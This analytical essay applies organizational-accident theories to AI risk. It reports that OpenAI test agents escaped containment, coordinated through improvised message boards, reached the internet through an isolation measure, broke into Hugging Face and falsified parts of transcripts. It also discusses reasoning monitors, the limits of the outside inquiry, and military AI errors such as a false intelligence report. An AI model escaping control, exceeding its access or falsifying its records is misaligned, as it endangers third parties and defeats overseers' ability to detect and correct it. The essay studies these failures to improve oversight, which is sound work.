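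Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their argument. A complete record of this kind of drift exists only after a disaster, and the signs they point to, such as resignations and revised safety policies, would also appear at labs that were learning and adapting. They propose checking whether policy changes follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest drift, but they leave this test to future work. They also concede that AI labs are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage.

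Most of their recommendations concern authority. Safety staff would report to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to release a model, and would have the power to stop a release. Managers would have to answer safety objections in writing. A model would move to a wider release only with positive evidence that it was safe.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is the best-documented case so far of a lab missing warnings, though Barkett and colleagues give it only two sentences.

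The dates come from OpenAI's technical report. In late May, an internal team saw an agent, a model working through a task on its own, using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

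On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Responders found the next day that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They fixed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. Testing resumed on July 7. On July 8 agents were on the internet again and had a new message board. The main intrusion at Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13.

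OpenAI did not know of its connection to the break-in when Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. Another alert on July 19 led OpenAI's investigators to the connection on July 20, and the company announced it on July 21.

According to OpenAI, the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. But one team had seen the board in May, and the June responders had also found it. OpenAI does not explain why neither observation reached those leaders, or why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. It comes closest when it says that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier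 response, but in a summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says they "should have".

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

The sequence is much like the one Perrow described leading up to Three Mile Island, when a memo about the accident at Davis-Besse stalled between departments, though no published account seems to make the comparison. Like NORAD's repair after November 1979, the July repair dealt with the fault that had just appeared and left others that could produce the same result.

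### What OpenAI changed

In its most important organizational change, OpenAI shifted the burden of proof for the most severe alerts. It now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This is close to what Barkett and colleagues recommend. But it might not have been enough on June 27, when responders correctly identified the source of the alert but misjudged its importance, so the effect of the change depends heavily on which alerts OpenAI counts as severe.

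OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, uses tools in training or testing. The company paused some training of its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which it says caused significant cost and delay. These decisions show that it cares about more than speed, although it acted after a public embarrassment.

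### Who set the terms of the outside inquiry

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, including one that OpenAI had requested. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs.

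OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the published findings. In return, the investigators could state whether it had removed anything important. The only important removal they reported was some details of how one model was trained. They took no payment. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but it invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total. They worked with about 1,300 agent transcripts.

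These terms gave the inquiry wide scope to examine the agents but limited what it could examine about the company. The late-May sighting fell outside the period covered. The June 27 alert fell within it, but nearly all the data came from July 7 or later, and the staff's response was not among the seven questions. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had brought it in to assist OpenAI's lawyers. A more adversarial inquiry may follow. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI.

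The investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. They acknowledge that they could not rule out that the model had misled them. A flaw that leads a model to misbehave may also affect its account of the misbehavior, which is a common-mode failure that Sagan would have recognized.

### Sagan's theory or missing precautions

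Sagan's pessimism about learning fits the weeks before the breach better than the weeks after it. Warnings in May, June and early July produced no lasting correction. But OpenAI admitted responsibility a day after making the connection, and five weeks later it published a 37-page report acknowledging that its training had sometimes rewarded similar behavior. American officials were much less open about the false alarms of 1979. However, OpenAI would have found denial difficult, since Hugging Face was investigating and had already gone to the FBI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also notes that OpenAI left the instructions it had given the agents out of its report.

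The record on secrecy supports Vaughan and Perrow more than Sagan. The people who needed the information did not have it, but no published evidence shows that anyone hid it. Internal messages from May and June could change that judgment.

Competing goals played a part. Accurate measurement conflicted with containment, although both served safety. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its models could be, so it switched off safeguards that would have hidden their full ability. Nothing OpenAI has published shows whether a release schedule or the cost of stopping influenced the decision on June 27.

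Perrow's theory also fits only in part. OpenAI describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is close to his idea of a normal accident. One of the measures limiting the agents' direct contact with the internet became their route to it, much as the bomber near Thule was both a safeguard and a hazard. However, the system was not tightly coupled on the human side, because the two weeks between the June alert and the main intrusion left plenty of time to intervene.

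Many security specialists blame the breach more simply on OpenAI's neglect of basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, largely agree. They think known methods would have prevented it, but they don't consider control of AI agents a solved problem, because more capable agents will need better controls. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, criticizes the company more harshly in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She blames it for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" and argues that talk of autonomous machines lets it avoid responsibility. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, warns that such talk also steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

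If the specialists are right, the breach was avoidable, which counts against Perrow. It counts less against Sagan, whose theory is partly about why organizations fail to take precautions they know about. NORAD's staff had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm. Kroll, Smart and colleagues draw on Perrow and Vaughan in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) to argue that in past disasters people usually knew of the hazards, but social, political and economic pressures kept organizations from acting. Kapoor and Narayanan also want organizational changes to make sure companies use the tools they have, and admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

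Negligence at one company cannot be the whole explanation. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes 44 earlier incidents, which METR collected, in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The whole industry may have come to accept weak controls, or strong ones may be harder to build than the specialists think. If such breaches stop once labs adopt the known methods, the specialists will have been right, but if they continue at labs with good containment and monitoring, Perrow's theory will look stronger.

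### The dismissed safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three researchers said Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.

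OpenAI has not given specifics, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The researchers fear that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement. This is plausible whichever account is right, since staff who are unsure what they may tell an investigator will probably say less, but so far the evidence for it is the researchers' own testimony.

### Reporting, investigation and audits

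Barkett and colleagues want an anonymous, no-fault system for reporting incidents, modeled on the one in American aviation. Sagan would probably answer that a promise not to punish people removes only one of their reasons for silence. A report can still embarrass a team or delay its project, and the factory workers in Mascini's study were most lenient toward colleagues in their own unit. AI labs have an advantage because their systems record much of what agents do whether or not anyone files a report. But those records need checking, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI maintains that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's legal reporting duties may not cover the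 model that did most of the work in the breach, because OpenAI used that model only internally.

METR wants independent researchers to lead, or at least review, investigations of the most serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and analyze training data. Sagan's work suggests this would be difficult because the organization under investigation controls the evidence and has an interest in the result. The Hugging Face inquiry supports this, since it had cooperative staff and good data but still did not cover OpenAI's own decisions. Barkett and colleagues point instead to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents independently of both the industry and its regulator and publishes its findings in full.

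An investigator with legal powers could demand the records of June 27, but fear of lawsuits might make staff more guarded. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, which would add to that fear. In aviation, American law reduces this conflict by barring the board's accident reports from civil suits for damages. A similar rule for AI would still let courts assign liability based on other evidence.

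Barkett and colleagues also want outside evaluators who can get access without a lab's cooperation and publish what they find. Sagan would probably object that such an auditor adds a layer of redundancy, which can encourage shirking. An auditor may also go easy on a client it wants to keep, which is a reason to fund evaluators from another source, as Barkett and colleagues propose.

Sagan's argument applies most strongly to auditors who only repeat a lab's own tests. An auditor could instead pick a sample of past alerts and trace who saw each one, what they decided and whom they told. At OpenAI, such an auditor would have had about six weeks, from late May to early July, to discover that one team knew about the message board but the leaders responsible for incident response did not.

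## Accidents with military AI

Sagan's book applies most directly to military AI, which involves the same armed forces and a similar problem. During the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, officers had to decide whether to believe a computer that showed a Soviet attack. Officers now use AI to analyze intelligence and plan operations, so they have to decide whether to believe a computer far more often.

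Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, applied Perrow's theory to weapons that choose their own targets. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he argued that the danger depends on how much damage a weapon can do before a person notices a fault and stops it. A soldier who misidentifies a target usually makes one mistake, but an autonomous weapon could repeat the mistake until it ran out of ammunition. Every weapon of the same type would have the same flaw, so many could fail at once. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argued in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) that many military uses of AI will remain prone to normal accidents. He concluded that promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

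Other scholars want militaries to manage autonomous weapons the way the US Navy manages its nuclear-powered carriers and submarines, which have excellent safety records. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) accepts those records but shares Dulac and colleagues' objection that researchers often studied operations outside combat. The Navy has also had decades to practice with its reactors, while an autonomous weapon may face an enemy's countermeasures for the first time in war.

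Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisited their argument from two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. They found that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work continued, for example on cybersecurity. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence and planning in Iran. Scharre and Depp also saw modest diplomatic progress, since China had publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. That agreement covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but not an AI error in an ordinary intelligence report, which could also bring two nuclear powers into conflict.

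### Ding's objection to both theories

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that both theories start too late because they examine what military organizations do with a system once they have it, while engineers and procurement officials make the decisive safety choices years earlier. One study he cites attributed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions in military aviation to the concept development stage.

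The US military has usually bought software by the *waterfall model*. Officials fix the requirements first, and then a contractor designs, builds and tests the system. The people who will operate it have little say until near the end. Ding thinks this causes accidents in several ways. Designers produce confusing displays because they do not know what operators need in combat. They also miss hazards that would be obvious to anyone who knew how crews use the equipment. By the time operators find a hazard in late testing, changing the design is too expensive.

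One of his cases is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had fought for a display that would show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. RCA did not include one, so crews had to calculate the rate themselves from successive readings. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours.

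### The Patriot failures of 1991 and 2003

Ding's best evidence concerns the Patriot, an American air defense system. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's computer clock became less accurate the longer it ran. GAO found in 1992 that the computer had been running for about 100 hours and that its clock was off by about a third of a second. Because a Scud moves so fast, the radar searched more than half a kilometer from the right place.

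Technical specialists already knew about the error and had written a patch. They gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding concludes that the accident was not "normal" in Perrow's sense, since people understood the cause and had a remedy. He goes too far in also saying that a better organizational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. Restarting the computer reset the clock, so the crew could have avoided the problem if someone had told them how often to restart it. According to GAO, the Army had warned Patriot units about "very long run times" four days before the attack but had not said how long that was. The Dhahran accident therefore supports Ding on the origin of the fault, but the Army also failed to pass on what it knew.

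The Patriot's errors in the 2003 Iraq War fit his theory better. On March 23 a Patriot shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile without hurting anyone. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The Patriot system was bad at telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, as training had already shown. A Pentagon advisory panel wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" why nobody had pushed through a thorough repair. Ding attributes this to the waterfall model, which Raytheon, the main contractor, had used to develop the software since winning a contract to modernize it in 1985. Operational tests had revealed that a Patriot might mistake an aircraft for a missile aimed at its radar, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor told crews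 about it in training. The Army Research Laboratory first investigated whether operators had been alert enough, but it ended up warning against blaming them too much and pointed to flawed design concepts.

Perrow's theory explains part of the record. Scharre used these shootdowns as an example of normal accidents. In the British crew's case, the Patriot operators had about a minute to decide, which shows how tight the coupling was. Ding grants that the loss of the F/A-18 fits the theory fairly well. Patriot radars close to each other and tracking the same aircraft could together produce a false missile track, and designers would have had trouble discovering this in advance. But the false tracks played no part in the other two incidents. High-reliability theory is also relevant, since the crews were inexperienced and trusted the automation too much. Ding doubts that experience would have helped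 much when the system gave them so little time and such poor information.

### The Kabul airlift as a contrasting case

Ding contrasts these failures with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, which moved more than 120,000 people in 17 days. The US Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, its development unit, which built its tools through repeated trials with users. The software began to fail as the number of flights grew beyond what its designers had planned for. The developers made several repairs within 12 hours, testing their changes on a separate copy of the software while liaison officers told them what users needed.

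The case shows that developers in close contact with users can repair software quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about accidents. Ding admits that it covers a single mission, and that a scheduling error would probably have forced an aircraft to land somewhere unsuitable, which is far less serious than shooting one down. He also says that continuous updating may not suit nuclear command and control. A stronger test would compare accident rates across several weapons programs that developed their software in different ways.

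### How far Ding departs from Sagan

Ding says he is building on both older theories, and his evidence mostly extends Sagan's. It counts against the claim that serious accidents are unavoidable, because a different way of buying software might have prevented several of these accidents. But Sagan's explanation relied heavily on competing interests and avoidance of blame, and Ding finds both in procurement. Established contractors profit from the waterfall model and have close ties to politicians and officials. Military officers usually staff the investigations and have reasons not to implicate senior procurement officials. The official report on the *Vincennes* mentions the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages and never mentions RCA.

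Ding's theory may explain the November 1979 false alarm, one of Sagan's cases, better than Ding realizes. NORAD's staff had foreseen the accident, and their superiors' refusal to buy a separate test computer was a decision about equipment made before it happened. Ding instead describes the false alarm as a coincidence that nobody could reasonably have predicted, which would fit Perrow's theory.

Ding's examples involve conventional software, and the remedy he proposes may work less well for AI. An engineer can find the line of code that makes a clock drift, but there is usually no single line that makes a trained model generate false information, so feedback from users may reveal the fault without showing how to fix it. Militaries also buy AI that companies developed for other customers, and Ding notes that collecting feedback from operators on commercial software may cost too much.

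### The Chinese ship in spring 2026

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described for CNN how a false report spread through the US military during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out the sequence of events that CNN's four anonymous sources described.

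An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified intercepts, and its answer about the cargo was wrong. The analyst went back to AI for help in writing this up in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the result circulated within the military. Commanders sent up aircraft, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. The operation stopped when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the chatbot's error. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

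Schuler does not name the officials who made this check, or say what made them look again or whether anyone other than the analyst reviewed the report before it circulated. These details largely determine which theory the incident supports. If the military always examines the original evidence before boarding a foreign ship, a planned safeguard worked, though rather late, and high-reliability theory gains some support. If one official happened to have doubts, the outcome owed more to luck. It also helped that a boarding takes hours or days to arrange, time that a Patriot crew would not have had.

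Perrow's theory fits the incident only loosely. The chatbot mixed its sources in a way that readers of the report could not see, which is a kind of interactive complexity. But people who work with chatbots know that they sometimes state falsehoods, so the failure was foreseeable. Ding's emphasis on early decisions fits better, because different parts of the military had adopted different AI systems without a common standard for verifying their output.

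Sagan's emphasis on competing goals also applies here. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that in February the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions. The staffing figures show that the department gave oversight a lower priority than adoption, though a fully staffed office might still have missed this report.

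One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war", which is possible but unproven. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious confrontation with China, but both governments would still have had chances to back down.

IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three Democratic senators asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, into the ship, a strike on Minab, Iran, and any similar failures the government had not disclosed. Press reports had linked the Minab strike to an AI targeting system that used outdated geographic data, but the senators offered no independent evidence for this. A July letter to the Pentagon from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) said the strike, on a girls' school, had reportedly killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children.

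### Human review as a safeguard

People took part at every stage of the ship incident. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, Biddle (2026) stresses that the error arose "under direct human supervision" and criticizes the AI industry for worrying more about machines that escape control. The IAPS policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* also warns that AI advice can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a human is formally in charge.

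A human reviewer is an independent safeguard only if the reviewer can see evidence that did not pass through the AI. Suppose an AI system makes an error in one report out of ten, and a reviewer who examines the original evidence misses one error in ten. One report in a hundred will then have an undetected error. If the reviewer sees only the AI's summary and misses eight errors in ten, eight reports in a hundred will have undetected errors, which is little better than the ten there would be with no reviewer. A second reviewer with the same summary would add even less, because whatever misled the first would probably mislead the second.

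The analyst's second use of AI made review harder because it put the false finding in the familiar format of an intelligence report, which gave readers less reason to suspect it. The officials who stopped the operation went back to the underlying intelligence, much as officers in June 1980 checked the direct sensor data. But the original evidence can have the same flaw as the AI's output. If the reports about Minab are right, a reviewer who checked the target against the same outdated data would have approved it.

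A lack of time also limits this safeguard. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes nuclear decisions ranging from those that leaders can consider for days or weeks to those they must make within minutes, as when they intend to launch on warning. Someone with only minutes can check another source of data only if designers have already put it in front of them. People are also not always more reliable than the machine. On the *Vincennes*, the crew got the aircraft's altitude wrong even though the computer had it right.

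### Nuclear safeguards for AI-run forces

So far, a mistaken or illegal order has had to pass through many people, any of whom might question or refuse it. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organization Forethought, warns that this protection will shrink as machines replace those people. Some air forces already plan for one crewed aircraft to direct several autonomous drones, which will not hesitate as human pilots might. If machines also took over the middle ranks, an outside hacker, a leader planning a coup or a flaw in the AI itself could misdirect much of the force from a single point.

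Torges proposes borrowing three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command. *Integrity of command* uses cryptography and secure equipment to ensure that forces act only on genuine orders. *Containment* limits how much of the force any one part of the network can control, and avoids weaknesses that all parts share. *Soundness of command* checks the orders themselves, either by requiring more than one party to approve the use of force or by having subordinates or machines refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

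Sagan's warning about added safeguards applies differently to each of these cases. Better authentication would keep out impostors, but it would not have helped with the Chinese ship, because the order to board would have been genuine. Authentication can also block genuine orders when equipment fails, which is the conflict Sagan saw between readiness and safety.

Containment is the strongest safeguard, because it loosens the system's coupling and does not depend on a backup. Dulac and colleagues credited the same approach for the safety of air traffic control. But if every drone runs the same AI model, a flaw in the model can appear in all of them at once, however strictly the network separates them. The barriers can also fail in unexpected ways. OpenAI found that its models had reached the internet through a measure meant to isolate them.

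Soundness of command is the most vulnerable to Sagan's objections. Two commanders who approve an attack based on the same AI report are not independent checks, and either may shirk by relying on the other to scrutinize it. A machine that refuses illegal orders will let an unlawful attack proceed if its data wrongly show a school as a military building. Commanders who trust these checks may also hand more decisions to machines, which would be overcompensation.

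Torges expects commanders to welcome safeguards that protect their control and resist those that constrain it. Sagan's account of interests inside organizations is consistent with this, as is American nuclear practice, in which the president can order a strike without anyone else's consent. The safeguard that would best protect against a bad order from the top therefore has the weakest nuclear precedent.

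A second approval is still worth requiring, but the second person needs separate evidence and enough time to examine it. Militaries could test whether their reviewers have both by planting a false AI report in an exercise and counting how many of the people approving the operation went back to the original intelligence. Bunn similarly wanted to learn from mock attacks at nuclear sites.
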